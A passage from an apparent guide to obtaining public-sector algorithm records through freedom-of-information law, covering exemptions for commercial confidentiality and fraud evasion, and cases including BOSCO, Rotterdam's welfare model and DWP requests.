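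Public bodies also predict that suppliers will refuse to work with them, but they have struggled to prove it. The Department for Work and Pensions once withheld the names of organisations that hosted unpaid work placements, arguing that the hosts would leave the scheme if it named them. Solicitors Journal reports that the regulator and the first tribunal accepted that this would be a commercial harm in principle, but found too little evidence that it would happen. The Court of Appeal dismissed the department's appeal in 2016. The regulator argues that transparency should attract bidders by helping them write better bids, and that the value of public contracts is itself an incentive.

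The credibility of the threat depends on who else buys the product. Bloch-Wehba notes that government agencies are the main or only customers of many companies that sell automated decision systems, so these companies would lose most of their business if they refused to sell to them. A large AI developer that earns a tiny share of its revenue from one department could easily stop selling to it if the department demanded the model's weights, but is unlikely to do so over the release of a prompt that the department's own staff wrote.

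Bloch-Wehba argues more broadly that Exemption 4 was never meant to cover how a government makes decisions. When Congress considered the law in the 1960s, it had in mind information that companies give the government, such as sales statistics, inventories, customer lists and manufacturing processes. A rule for deciding who receives Medicaid is part of the government's own decision-making, even if a contractor wrote it.

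I find this persuasive on what the law should protect, but less reliable as a guide to what an American court would decide.

Bloch-Wehba acknowledges that courts have rarely considered requests for proprietary software central to government decisions, and that *Argus Leader* made it easier to plausibly claim secrecy. The judge in the CLERVER case would have let the Department of Energy withhold that program under Exemption 4 even if it had been an agency record. Congress could settle the question by changing the exemption. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study* (2025) describes Ronald Capaldi's narrower proposal to stop agencies from using the exemption to hide contractors' procedures for processing records requests with AI.

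Courts sometimes compromise by letting the parties to a lawsuit see a program on condition that they tell nobody else. Dräger, which makes breathalysers, discloses its source code to defendants on these terms. When two defence experts presented a report on flaws in the code at a conference of drink-driving lawyers, the company accused them of defamation and of breaking the confidentiality order. In Idaho, people challenging cuts to their Medicaid budgets rejected a similar offer and insisted that everyone in the programme should be able to see how the state calculated the budgets. Bunnell (2021), who considers state open records laws feeble, proposes an independent Algorithmic Transparency Commission for states or cities. Confidential inspection may be a reasonable compromise for code, but it is a poor substitute for publishing error rates, which people need to debate whether the government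 should use the system.

Brauneis and Goodman concluded that the public often needs other information more than code. They wanted agencies to disclose what a program predicts, which data its developers used or left out, the policy choices they made and the results of any validation. A requester who asks for this information first avoids the supplier's strongest argument, which is that its code is confidential.

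### Challenging the refusal

A British requester can raise the following points in a request for internal review, and an American in an appeal to the agency.

**Requesters can ask for reasons for each item.** The body should identify the exemption for each passage it withheld, the harm it expects and who would suffer it. In American litigation, agencies usually have to provide such a list, called a Vaughn index after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*. Requesters can ask for something similar before they sue, though the agency may not provide it. In Britain, requesters can also ask when the body consulted the supplier and what the supplier replied. If the body never consulted the supplier, the Derry decision is a good answer to its claim.

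**A requester can ask for the parts of a record that the body can separate.** Under the US federal act, agencies must release any reasonably separable part of a record, and the Channel 4 ruling supports the same request in Britain. It often helps to agree that some details can be removed, such as unit prices and descriptions of the supplier's technology. The body then has to explain why the accuracy targets are secret.

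**A requester can show that the information is already public.** It may appear in the supplier's brochures, patents or conference talks, in evidence from court cases, or in the same contract as released by another public body. For example, a requester who was refused records about the Arnold Foundation's tool could have shown the court what other courts had released to Brauneis and Goodman. The British regulator considers that commercial information permanently loses its confidentiality once it has been in the public domain, even if it is no longer accessible.

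**Bids are most sensitive while a competition is under way.** A body may also argue that releasing the current contract would distort the next competition, but it has to show that one is likely within a reasonable time. Cranfield University lost on this point in 2012 because the tribunal thought the Ministry of Defence was unlikely to put its teaching contract out to tender again. Older information can still be sensitive, as the tribunal found in the leisure services case with a two-year-old account of how the company allocated its resources.

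**Where the law allows it, a requester can argue that disclosure is in the public interest.** The argument should focus on the missing information rather than on transparency in general. In a 2016 case, the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills had published most of a contract for advising manufacturers, but without clear information on service levels, monitoring or performance. The tribunal ordered it to release more so that people could hold it to account. A requester could make the same argument about a fraud-scoring system if the published contract omits the accuracy that the supplier promised.

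People requesting records from US federal agencies can argue that the agency produced the information itself, that the supplier has not kept it private, or that the agency has not identified any foreseeable harm from disclosure. They can't rely on a public interest test.

A British request for review might read:

> Please review your decision to withhold the contract and the accuracy report. For each withheld passage, please tell me which exemption you rely on, what harm you expect, and what evidence the supplier has given you. I do not need unit prices or descriptions of how the supplier's software works. Section 41 does not normally cover the agreed terms of a contract or a report by your own staff. If you rely on section 43, please consider that the software scores 100,000 claims a year and that nobody outside the department can tell how many honest claimants it flags.

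### Contract clauses that prevent the dispute

A public body has the most power over a supplier before it signs a contract. The Knight Institute essay proposes that governments consider bidders' commitments to openness alongside their prices, and make contracts conditional on sharing data. A bill introduced in Washington state in 2019 would have banned non-disclosure clauses in contracts for automated decision systems and required that state agencies and third parties be able to inspect the systems. It did not become law, but a public body can put the same terms in its own contracts.

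The most useful clause limits confidentiality to a short list, as in Florida, with a reason and an end date for each item. The contract also needs a delivery clause that covers the documents people are likely to request. Another clause should let the body test the system and publish the results without permission. Together these might read:

> The department may disclose this contract and any information it receives under the contract, except the items in Schedule 4. Schedule 4 states why each item is confidential and the date its confidentiality ends. The supplier will deliver the list of inputs, all test results and a description of each new version before the department uses that version. The department may test the software and publish the results. The supplier will reply within five working days if the department consults it about a request for information.

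These terms don't override the law. A British body would still have to consider whether an exemption applies to an item in Schedule 4, and might have to release it. But the terms would make it very difficult for a supplier to claim that it expected the error rates to stay secret.

A small council may not be able to negotiate such terms with a large AI company, which will usually offer its standard contract. A national purchasing body could negotiate them once for every council that buys through it. The best opportunity to add them to an existing contract is the next renewal or amendment, when the supplier again wants something from the public body.

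## Answering a claim that disclosure would help fraud, crime or attack

A supplier's consent may end a dispute over trade secrets, but the housing department could still withhold its list of inputs because fraudsters might use it. This argument from evasion is that people who know what a system looks for can avoid detection. Public bodies use the argument too broadly, but it is sometimes right, so a requester needs to know which documents it applies to.

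| Law | What disclosure must threaten | Public interest test |
|---|---|---|
| UK act, section 31 | Prevention or detection of crime, tax collection, immigration controls and other law enforcement | Yes |
| US federal act, Exemption 7(E) | Law enforcement techniques and procedures, or guidelines whose release could help people get around the law | No |
| Dutch Woo | Detection and prosecution of offences, or inspection and supervision by public authorities | Yes |
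| French code on relations between the public and the administration | Detection and prevention of offences, or the security of government information systems | No |

Section 31 has the same two levels of likelihood as the British exemption for commercial harm, and the public body must show that disclosure would cause the harm. In the United States, Exemption 7(E) applies only to law enforcement records. A fraud score that sends claims to investigators would probably qualify, while a program that only calculates payments probably would not. Appeals courts disagree about whether an agency must show a risk of evasion to withhold techniques, or only to withhold guidelines. The appeals court in Washington requires this for both but doesn't demand much proof.

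### Testing the argument from evasion

The argument has three premises:

1. People who learn the criteria can change their behaviour or their answers.
2. Enough of them would escape detection to make the system noticeably worse.
3. That harm outweighs the benefit of public scrutiny.

Suppose the housing department's score uses a claimant's age and the number of days between a change of address and the claim. A requester asks for both criteria and the share of flags that turned out to be wrong.

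Disclosing a system's use of age could help fraudsters, because people can lie about their age even though they can't change it. According to Currie and Spring, the National Audit Office thought that people defrauding Universal Credit, the main British benefit, were more likely to say they were over 25, because the payment is higher. A gang using stolen identities can also choose identities of a suitable age. The department can check a stated age against other records, so disclosure would help a lone claimant very little and an organised group somewhat more.

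Timing is much easier to change. If the score adds points to claims made within seven days of a move, a fraudster can wait until the eighth day and lose only a week's benefit. Disclosing that timing affects the score, while withholding the seven-day limit, would leave the fraudster guessing how long to wait but would still reveal something useful.

Nobody can rewrite a claim to exploit the fact that four in five flags are wrong. The share of fraud that the score misses is a little more sensitive, because someone who learns that half of all fraud goes undetected may decide to risk committing it. A requester who expects resistance can ask for the share of wrong flags first.

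Even if some people do change their behaviour, the system may not become much worse. In the earlier example, the score led investigators to 1,000 frauds among 100,000 claims. If one in ten of those fraudsters changed an answer after reading the criteria, and half of them escaped as a result, the loss would be

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50

and investigators would still find 950. These figures are invented, but they are the ones a department has to estimate if it says that disclosure would defeat its system. The estimate would be much worse if a gang used the criteria to design hundreds of new claims.

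Random checks limit the damage disclosure could do. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sends its caseworkers some randomly chosen low-risk claims without telling them which ones they are. These checks could still catch a fraudster who knew every criterion in the department's model, and a rise in fraud among the random claims would be a sign that people were evading the model.

The benefit of scrutiny depends on what the requester would learn. A list of inputs is more useful than the name of a server, because only the list can expose discrimination. Secrecy can also hurt the government. The Dutch state argued that people would adapt their behaviour if it published the risk indicators for SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law authorising SyRI, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

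The cyberattack argument is about people breaking into a system rather than getting a good score from it. If a department names the exact version of its software, an attacker can look up known weaknesses. Requesters rarely need that detail and can offer to leave it out. The risk of a cyberattack is a weaker reason for withholding a program's rules, and Spain's Supreme Court rejected a security argument in the BOSCO case.

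### The Home Office's marriage tool

The argument that disclosure would help people evade checks had its most thorough test in Britain in a case about software that screens couples for sham marriages. Registrars must refer a couple to the Home Office if one partner has limited or no immigration status and does not prove an exemption. The software then gives the couple a pass or a fail. Couples who fail must wait longer to marry while officials investigate whether the marriage is a sham.

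In November 2020, the charity Public Law Project asked the Home Office whether it still used the tool and whether nationality was a factor, and requested any impact assessments and guidance. The Home Office confirmed that it used the tool and released an equality impact assessment, but blacked out the list of eight criteria. By the hearing, it had disclosed three of them: the registrar's observations of the couple, the number of journeys they had taken together, and the difference in their ages. It said it released the age difference because this was the only criterion related to a characteristic protected by discrimination law.

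The assessment also charted results by nationality. Couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner failed between 20 and 25 per cent of the time. The rate was about 15 per cent for couples with a Pakistani partner and 10 per cent for those with an Indian one. The chart couldn't show whether the tool was unfair, because sham marriages may be more common in some groups, or investigators may have looked harder for them.

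The charity wanted the other five criteria but not their weights. Its expert witness Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, told the First-tier Tribunal in *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023) that a list of inputs is enough to check for direct discrimination and to look for inputs that stand in for a protected characteristic. Its other expert witness, Joe Tomlinson, a professor of public law, said that people can't change some criteria and would need a lot of effort or information to exploit others. He added that the Home Office had already disclosed criteria that people could in theory manipulate.

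The tribunal dismissed the appeal. It found that people would predictably adapt their behaviour or answers, and considered the Home Office best placed to judge the harm. It accepted there would be some indirect discrimination, but thought the criteria would not help anyone understand it. That is hard to reconcile with Binns's evidence, since it is difficult to find out why a model treats groups differently without knowing its inputs. The tribunal also said people had other remedies, such as judicial review and data protection rights.

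The charity lost again at the Upper Tribunal in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024). The judge ruled that a tribunal can accept a risk of evasion without examples of past evasion. He also thought the experts had said too little about dishonesty. People can lie, and a criminal network can choose couples who meet fewer of the criteria. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can exploit a fixed characteristic.

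But the Upper Tribunal decided only that the first panel had made no legal error that mattered, not that it had reached the best conclusion. It acknowledged that the panel should have dealt with the exceptions that limit data protection rights in immigration and crime cases. Another panel could weigh similar criteria differently, especially with better evidence of how people might exploit each one.

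The charity also failed to get the figures behind the chart. It first asked for "copies of any equality impact assessments", and made clear only at internal review that it also wanted the underlying analysis. The first panel treated this as a new request. Anyone requesting an assessment should therefore ask from the start for the data and calculations behind any figures or charts in it.

The partial release was still valuable. In *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*, Public Law Project announced a separate challenge to the tool itself and quoted the tribunal's finding that there would be some indirect discrimination.

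### Fifty-one requests to the Department for Work and Pensions

Currie and Spring collected 51 requests to DWP about fraud detection. DWP fully answered seven, partly answered 24, refused 16 and said it held nothing relevant to the other four. When it refused all or part of a request, it usually cited section 31.

DWP used the exemption for very different kinds of information. It withheld details of its models, staff training manuals, data sources and trial results. It also refused a request for the error rate of its Advances Model, which scores people who ask for a loan while they wait for their first Universal Credit payment. The argument that disclosure would help people evade detection is plausible for some details of the model but weak for the error rate.

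The department was also inconsistent. After it completed a fairness analysis of the Advances Model in February 2024, it refused two requesters such an analysis, then released the document to a third. It released one data protection impact assessment, number 1300, three times, with far fewer redactions the last time. These assessments describe how a project uses personal data and what could go wrong. If a department has safely released a passage to one person, it can hardly argue that releasing it to another would help criminals.

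Between 2019 and 2021, four requests for named kinds of document, such as data-sharing agreements, produced lightly redacted copies, while general questions about fraud detection usually led to a partial answer or a refusal. From 2020, the department used section 31 more often to refuse documents as well. Requesters then almost always had to complain to the regulator to get an impact assessment.

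In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch asked the Department for Work and Pensions for the impact assessments of any profiling, machine learning or AI in its Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, which looks for fraud. The department refused, and he complained to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). After one of the regulator's staff visited to look at the documents and discuss how to redact them, the department released redacted versions in February 2023. ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2023) found that the release was late but upheld the redactions.

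Hurfurt appealed. The department's assessments had mixed the risk of harm to claimants from the use of their data with threats to the department's own systems. On the second day of the hearing, in May 2024, the department's lawyer said it would release more about the risks to claimants, including the scores it had given those risks. Other requesters can ask for just that part of an assessment and say that they don't need the part about security.

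The First-tier Tribunal's *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) dismissed the rest of the appeal in March, almost four years after the request. The department had little evidence of actual evasion. It gave the panel press reports of two gangs that had made false claims, one for £53.9 million. The gangs had used stolen identities or fake documents, and neither report suggested that they knew anything about how the department processed data. A witness could not say whether criminals had ever exploited unpublished information about the department's systems.

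Unlike the panel in the marriage case, this one gave the department's opinion no significant weight. It relied on the common-sense view that a fraudster will avoid a benefit the department is watching closely, just as a thief will avoid a street with cameras. That reasoning is sound for current operations, but it doesn't extend to an average error rate. The panel noted that most of the withheld text was not about AI or bias, so releasing it would have added little to the public's understanding of either.

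The department also relied on the *mosaic effect*, in which pieces of information that are harmless alone become useful in combination. The panel accepted this in principle, as did the panel in the marriage case. But the department kept no register of what it had already released, which makes it hard to know what one more piece would add. The panel also said that a body should not restrict an answer just because somebody might ask for more later. A requester can ask which published facts the body has in mind, and how someone would combine them with the withheld passage.

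### Predictive policing in New York

Police forces can argue more convincingly than most public bodies that disclosure would help people evade detection. A burglar who knew which streets an algorithm had selected for patrols tonight could go somewhere else. Last year's map would help him much less, and the results of a trial of the algorithm would hardly help him at all.

In 2016 the Brennan Center asked the New York Police Department for records about its testing, development and use of predictive policing software. The police refused, and the centre sued that December. A year later, a judge in Manhattan ordered the department to release some of the records. They showed that the police had tried software from three companies, Azavea, KeyStats and PredPol, before building their own. It is hard to see how this information could help anyone commit a burglary, but New Yorkers could learn from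 it which companies had tried to sell software to their police and which part of the government to question about the system now in use.

### Refusals to confirm or deny

Under section 31(3) of the UK act, a body can refuse to confirm or deny that it holds the information if the answer itself would be likely to harm law enforcement. Americans call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA refused to confirm or deny having records about.

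A body that neither confirms nor denies holding information has to give that reply consistently, whether or not it holds any. If it said "no" whenever it held nothing and refused to comment only when it held something, people would soon learn that a refusal meant "yes". The reply is therefore no evidence that a system exists. It prevents a requester from finding out whether there is a system at all, which every later request depends on. The UK register leaves such tools out too.

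Requesters can sometimes overcome such a refusal, as Thomas Elsbury did. He runs a business specialising in tax relief for research and development, and he suspected that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) was using a language model to write to companies claiming the relief. Some of its letters had American spellings and didn't fit the facts of the claim. In December 2023 he asked how the compliance team used language models, which ones it had chosen, and how it protected companies' confidential research.

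HMRC replied that it held the information but would not release it, and repeated this after an internal review. When Elsbury complained to the regulator, the ICO, HMRC said it should instead have refused to confirm or deny that it held the information. The ICO agreed in its *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), reasoning that uncertainty about what HMRC held would deter fraudsters.

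In August 2025, the First-tier Tribunal overturned that decision in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025). The panel said that HMRC had twice confirmed that it held the information and was trying, too late, to take that back. It also found that HMRC had given no evidence that confirmation would help fraudsters, and that the Information Commissioner had given too little weight to transparency. Secrecy might be doing harm, because honest companies that suspected AI of rejecting their claims were giving up on the relief.

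The panel found as a fact that HMRC's letters indicated the use of AI, but nobody had challenged Elsbury's evidence, because the regulator did not attend the hearing, and American spellings are weak proof of AI use. The ruling is therefore better evidence of what a tribunal expects from a public body than of whether HMRC used AI.

The tribunal ordered HMRC to tell Elsbury whether it held the information in each part of the request, and then either release it or give a new reason for refusing. Craggs (2025), in *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*, describes the order more broadly, as requiring HMRC to reveal whether it had used AI.

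A requester who receives a refusal to confirm or deny can look for an official statement that the system exists, which might be in a tender, a minister's answer to parliament or the body's annual accounts, which prompted most of the requests to DWP. Widening the question can also help, because a fraudster learns less from confirmation that some team in a department of thousands uses a language model than from confirmation that one compliance team does. Under section 31(3), the body must also apply the public interest test to the confirmation, separately from the documents. The public may have a strong interest in knowing that a system exists even if its criteria should stay secret.

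### What a requester can still obtain

When a body has a good reason to withhold its current criteria, a requester can ask for closely related information that is less useful for evasion.

Old versions of a system become less sensitive as the system changes. France's family benefits agency released earlier versions of its scoring code while keeping the current one secret. If a public body objects that the new version is much the same, the requester can ask it to withhold only the parts still in use.

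**Criteria without thresholds** show which factors a system uses but not how to get past it. The housing department could release "time since last change of address" and withhold the seven-day threshold and the points. If it says even the names of the criteria are too revealing, the requester can ask it to consider each one separately, starting with those that claimants can't change and those that might disadvantage a protected group. The requester can also quote the Home Office's reason for releasing the age difference, which is a useful precedent but isn't binding.

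Aggregate results are usually the best alternative. The number of people flagged, the share of flags that were wrong and the results for different groups show how the system treats people but not how to deceive it. If one group is so small that its figures might identify someone, the body can combine that group with another.

Impact assessments are worth requesting early because they should exist for any risky use of personal data. At a mySociety event, Gabriel Geiger of Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that has investigated welfare algorithms across Europe, described the order in which he asks for information. He first asks the press office for the software's name and type, what data it uses and whether a private company is involved. He then requests documents that any large IT project should have, such as impact assessments, contracts and the guide to the database. Next he asks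 for caseworkers' manuals, the full list of variables and their weights, and performance evaluations. He leaves source code, training data and the model until last because governments resist releasing them most.

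## Obtaining source code and trained models

Geiger asks for code and models last, but requesters sometimes get them. Journalists obtained a complete fraud model from Rotterdam, campaigners obtained old scoring code from France's family benefits agency, and a non-profit newsroom in Spain won a Supreme Court order for the code of a benefits program.

American requesters have had less predictable results, as Fink's 2017 study showed. Gilmore, for example, lost because CLERVER did not count as an agency record. In the Spanish case, the government accepted that software is public information, and France's access law explicitly covers source code. Disputes in Spain and France have therefore been mostly about exemptions.

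### Seven years of litigation over BOSCO

Spain gives poorer households an electricity discount called the *bono social*. The discount is 35 per cent for vulnerable consumers and 50 per cent for severely vulnerable ones, according to the Supreme Court's judgment in the case (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*, 2025). The income limit depends on household size and is higher if, for example, someone in the household has a disability or has suffered gender violence. Large families and pensioners on the minimum pension qualify whatever their income.

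Since November 2017, electricity companies have used a government program called BOSCO to check who qualifies. A company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO reports whether the applicant meets the requirements, does not meet them, or can't be checked. The company has to follow the result. BOSCO gives a reason only when it can't carry out the check, so an applicant it wrongly rejects has little to base a complaint on.

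Far fewer people received the discount than the government had expected. *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), by Civio, the newsroom that brought the case, reports that 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries received it, when the previous government had predicted 2.5 million. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, by FSFE, a European group that campaigns for free software, reports about 1.5 million of 4.5 million. These figures don't show how many people BOSCO wrongly rejected, because the application process was complicated and many people may never have applied.

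Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical documents and source code in 2018. The ministry did not reply, so Civio complained to Spain's transparency council. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification, the test results and anything else that explained how the program worked. The council let the ministry withhold the source code as intellectual property.

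Those documents were enough for Civio to show that BOSCO was denying the discount to people entitled to it, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code*. Civio later told the Supreme Court that the program had wrongly rejected widows and had required a form of consent from large families that the regulations did not mention. Civio knew the regulations well because it had already built a public tool with Spain's market regulator that let people check whether they qualified.

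Civio went to court for the code. A specification describes what programmers were supposed to write, but they may have written something else. If the regulations set a limit of "no more than" a certain income and a programmer typed "less than", people exactly at the limit would lose the discount, and only the code or a well-chosen test would reveal the error.

A judge dismissed Civio's case on 30 December 2021, and the National Court dismissed its appeal on 30 April 2024. The courts also ordered Civio to pay costs of €2,000 and €1,500.

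Both courts accepted the government's arguments about intellectual property and security. An official who managed BOSCO's technology argued that an attacker could study the code to find an unknown flaw. The attacker might then read applicants' personal data, mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers or use the ministry's image for fraud. In a second report, the National Cryptologic Centre said that revealing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more severe. The National Court added that BOSCO was only a tool, and that judges could still review the decisions it led to.

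Some of these risks had little to do with the code. As Civio pointed out, the ministry's image is already on its websites, and the code shouldn't contain passwords for other agencies' databases. The government had also published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, while fighting to keep BOSCO's secret. The argument about unknown flaws was more serious, since reading a program's code can make it easier to attack.

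### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The Supreme Court heard the case on 8 July 2025 and ruled for Civio on 11 September. By then, the transparency council no longer opposed disclosure.

The judges rejected some of Civio's arguments. They held that BOSCO was a computer program and not itself a regulation, so copyright covered its code, as Civio had conceded at the hearing. They also ruled that the government could raise in court grounds for secrecy that the council had not relied on. A Spanish requester who wins before the council on one exemption may therefore have to answer others later.

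Spanish law requires an authority to weigh the harm from disclosure against the interest in access. The court found that disclosure would do little harm to the state's copyright interests. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and help them recover their investment, but the state had written BOSCO because the law required it to and wasn't competing in a market with it. The risk of someone misusing a copy could not alone justify secrecy.

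The court could not reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure created some security risk, but it could decide whether that risk justified a refusal. The Cryptologic Centre had described a risk that applies to every program, and if that were enough to refuse a request, nobody could obtain any source code. The National Court had also failed to weigh the risk against the benefits of disclosure.

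The judges then weighed the competing interests themselves. The code contained no applicants' personal data, and any security risk was limited to a narrow task. Publication might improve security, because officials would write more careful code and outsiders could report flaws. The court could present this only as a possibility, because neither side had shown how publication would affect BOSCO in practice.

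The arguments for disclosure were stronger. BOSCO makes decisions without involving an official, usually gives no reasons, and repeats any mistake for every applicant in the same position. In 2024 Spain's data protection agency had classed BOSCO's output as an automated decision, which undermined the claim that it was only a tool. No independent authority checked that such programs worked correctly. The Tribunal Supremo concluded that explaining BOSCO's functions was not enough, because only the code would let someone check in detail whether its instructions matched the law.

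The court also gave weight to Civio's work as a watchdog, which is a good argument for Spanish requesters to give their reasons even though they don't have to.

### What the BOSCO ruling leaves open

The court's general rule is that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, and the only code it ordered the government to release was BOSCO's. Civio goes further than the judgment when it describes the ruling as applying to any algorithm that public administrations use and that affects citizens.

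The case was unusually favourable to the requester. The state owned the program, the program decided on a social right, and its rules were supposed to translate published regulations. If the housing department had bought its fraud score from a company, the state would not own the program and the rules would not be a translation of published regulations. The government also argued that disclosure would harm its inspection work, but the Supreme Court rejected this because the lower court had given no reasons for accepting it. An agency with better evidence could try the argument again. FSFE notes that the ruling sets no binding standard outside Spain.

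One of the court's reasons may also weaken if Spain gives an independent body the job of checking such programs, because a ministry could then argue that outsiders no longer need the code. A requester could respond by asking whether that body has examined the program and published its findings.

It is also unclear what Civio may do with the code. The court suggested that the government could reduce the risk to its copyright by, for example, forbidding Civio to republish the code or use it for other purposes, or by imposing a duty of confidentiality, but its order set no conditions. A ban on republishing the code would still let Civio publish the errors it finds, while a duty to keep everything about the code confidential would defeat the purpose of the ruling.

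In its management report for 2025, Civio said it was still waiting for the government to hand over the code at the end of the year, and made enforcing the ruling a goal for 2026. Such delays are common in Spain. The same report describes an investigation which found that, between 2015 and March 2025, central government had not complied with 324 transparency rulings, and regional and local bodies had not complied with 942.

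Civio has since begun to test the ruling elsewhere. In *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, Vink (2026) reports that Civio was preparing new requests in August, and that its priorities included algorithms in social security and public employment services. Civio also planned to record which bodies refused and why, and to choose two or three cases for possible litigation.

Other requesters can copy parts of Civio's approach without spending seven years in court. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* collects the case documents, including the functional analysis and use cases that the ministry released, and requesters elsewhere can ask for these types of documents by name. At the Supreme Court, Civio also offered to accept only the code that makes the decision. The judges ordered the release of all the code, but this narrower request can be a good fallback because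 it leaves out the code that connects to other databases, which is probably the most sensitive part.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

Anyone can look up what BOSCO is supposed to do because its rules are in the regulations, but Rotterdam's model had no such published standard. The city used the model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 people on welfare by their estimated risk of breaking the rules. The consultancy Accenture built the first version, and the city developed it further. Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, after the city's audit office warned that it could produce biased results.

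Lighthouse Reports requested the system under Dutch access law and published its findings in March 2023 with WIRED and several Dutch news organisations. The city had released the source code, the trained model, the list of 315 inputs and documents about the model's performance. It also released the training data by accident, because some charts it sent as web pages contained the underlying records from about 12,700 past investigations.

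That accident shows why both sides should check files before publishing them. A chart may display only totals while the file behind it contains a row for every person. Officials can avoid disclosing those rows by sending the chart as an image and the totals as a separate table.

The model consisted of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about a person, such as whether they are over 30 and whether they have children, and each path through the questions ends in a number. The model adds up the trees' numbers. In a common version of this method, the formula used in logistic regression then turns the total into a probability. Nobody can easily tell what 500 trees do together by reading them, but a computer can score a person almost instantly.

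The reporters ran fictional welfare recipients through the model, changing one characteristic at a time. Being a woman, having children and having difficulty with Dutch each raised the score. These tests are much better evidence than the list of inputs, which shows only that the model had information about gender and language, not whether that information raised or lowered the score.

The files also showed how the program handled comments that caseworkers wrote about a person. It recorded some of these only as whether a comment existed, so a compliment and a criticism counted the same. A list of inputs would not have revealed this problem, because someone who read only the input's name might have assumed that the model used what the caseworker had written.

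Tests on invented people can't show how many real people the model treated unfairly, or how often its flags were wrong. The tests also cover a model that Rotterdam had already stopped using. Having stopped using it may have made the city more willing to release it, since nobody could use the files to escape a current investigation.

Few authorities have been as open. Sweden's social insurance agency refused to tell Lighthouse and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* how its fraud model worked. The reporters instead went to the inspectorate that supervises the agency and obtained data about the people the model had selected. In 2024 they reported that it disproportionately selected women and people with foreign backgrounds. A requester who can't get a model from the body that runs it should therefore ask whether an auditor or inspectorate has records about it.

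Amsterdam later gave reporters detailed access to Smart Check, a model it had designed to select welfare applications for closer examination. Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* published their account in 2025. The city had limited the model to 15 inputs and tried to correct its biases, but abandoned it after a 2023 pilot because biases reappeared. The access let outsiders see how the city had tried to make the model fair and why it failed.

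Dutch access law does not guarantee access to source code, even when the program has little effect on anyone's rights. Jos van den Oever, a volunteer for the Free Software Foundation Europe, could not run Debat Direct, the app that shows debates in the Dutch House of Representatives, on his devices. He asked parliament for the app's source code, but it stayed secret after legal proceedings. Rotterdam's release is therefore a useful example for other requesters, but it doesn't give them a right to the same files.

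### French scoring code

France recognized source code as an administrative document earlier than most countries. Its commission on access to administrative documents (CADA) took this view in January 2015, after a requester sought the code that the tax authority used to simulate income tax. The Digital Republic Law of 2016 then added source code to the statutory list of administrative documents. Exemptions still apply, and the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) notes that French courts have sometimes blocked access since the law came into force.

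People can read code released on paper, but they have to retype or scan it before running it. In 2016 the French education ministry sent Droits des lycéens, an association of school students, a paper printout of about 20 pages containing the code of a program that allocated university places. A request for code should ask for the original electronic files.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, asked the family benefits agency for the code it used to score people for investigation. The score affects households totalling more than 30 million people. The agency refused to release the version in use but supplied earlier ones. In November 2023 the group published two of these, used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018.

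The code included the weight of each factor, so the group could calculate scores for typical households. Having a low income, being unemployed, living in a disadvantaged area and spending a large part of one's income on rent all raised the score. These are signs of poverty, so investigators who followed the score would spend more of their time on poor households.

The agency could reply that poor households receive the benefits with the most complicated rules, so they make more mistakes in their claims. The code shows that the model gave points for poverty, but only the results of investigations could show how well those points predicted overpayments. Even perfect predictions would not settle whether the agency should investigate poor people more often because the rules for their benefits are harder to follow.

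The agency may have changed the inputs since an old version was used, which weakens that version as evidence, but it is still a good basis for a second request. Someone who knows that the 2014 model used the share of income spent on rent can ask whether the current model still uses it, or when the agency removed it and for any record of that decision. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to end the scoring.

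### What an outsider can do with the files

The French and Dutch releases were so informative because they included the numbers the models had learned as well as the surrounding code. The table shows what a requester could do with other combinations of files.

| Files | What they make possible | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Code of a rule-based program | Comparing each rule with the law and calculating any result | Whether staff enter the right data |
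| Code used to train a model, without weights | Seeing the inputs and how the program prepares them | How much each input counts |
| Code and weights of a scoring model | Scoring invented people and changing one input at a time | How often the score is wrong about real people |
| Weights of a language model, without the prompt | Asking the model questions | How the department uses it |
| Weights, prompt and settings of a language model | Repeating much of what the department does | What other documents the system gives the model |

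Suppose the housing department trained its own fraud model and releases the code and weights. The model gives one invented claimant a total of −0.4, which the logistic regression formula turns into a score of 40 out of 100. Changing only the claimant's nationality adds 0.9 to the total and raises the score to 62. Both scores are below the department's threshold of 70, so neither claim would go to an investigator.

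A second claimant starts with a total of 0.3, or a score of 57. The same change raises the total to 1.2 and the score to 77, so this claimant would now face an investigation because of nationality. Nationality adds the same amount to the total in both cases, but whether it leads to an investigation depends on how close the claimant already is to the threshold. To estimate how many people this affects, the requester also needs to know how many real claimants have scores just below 70. A table of the number of claims at each score would show this without naming anyone.

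Nobody can test every combination of inputs. A model with 300 yes-or-no inputs has 2³⁰⁰ possible claimants, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Testers have to choose which claimants to invent, and unrealistic ones can mislead them. A 19-year-old with 30 years of rent payments might get a strange score, but no such person will ever apply. It is better to start from realistic households and vary the characteristics that matter in law.

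Tests can also mislead if the outsider's copy works differently from the department's. One program might record a missing answer as zero and another as "unknown", so the model would produce different scores from the same form. A requester should ask for the code that prepares the data, the software versions, and any test cases and expected scores the department already has. If the copy gives the same scores in those cases, it probably works the same way as the department's.

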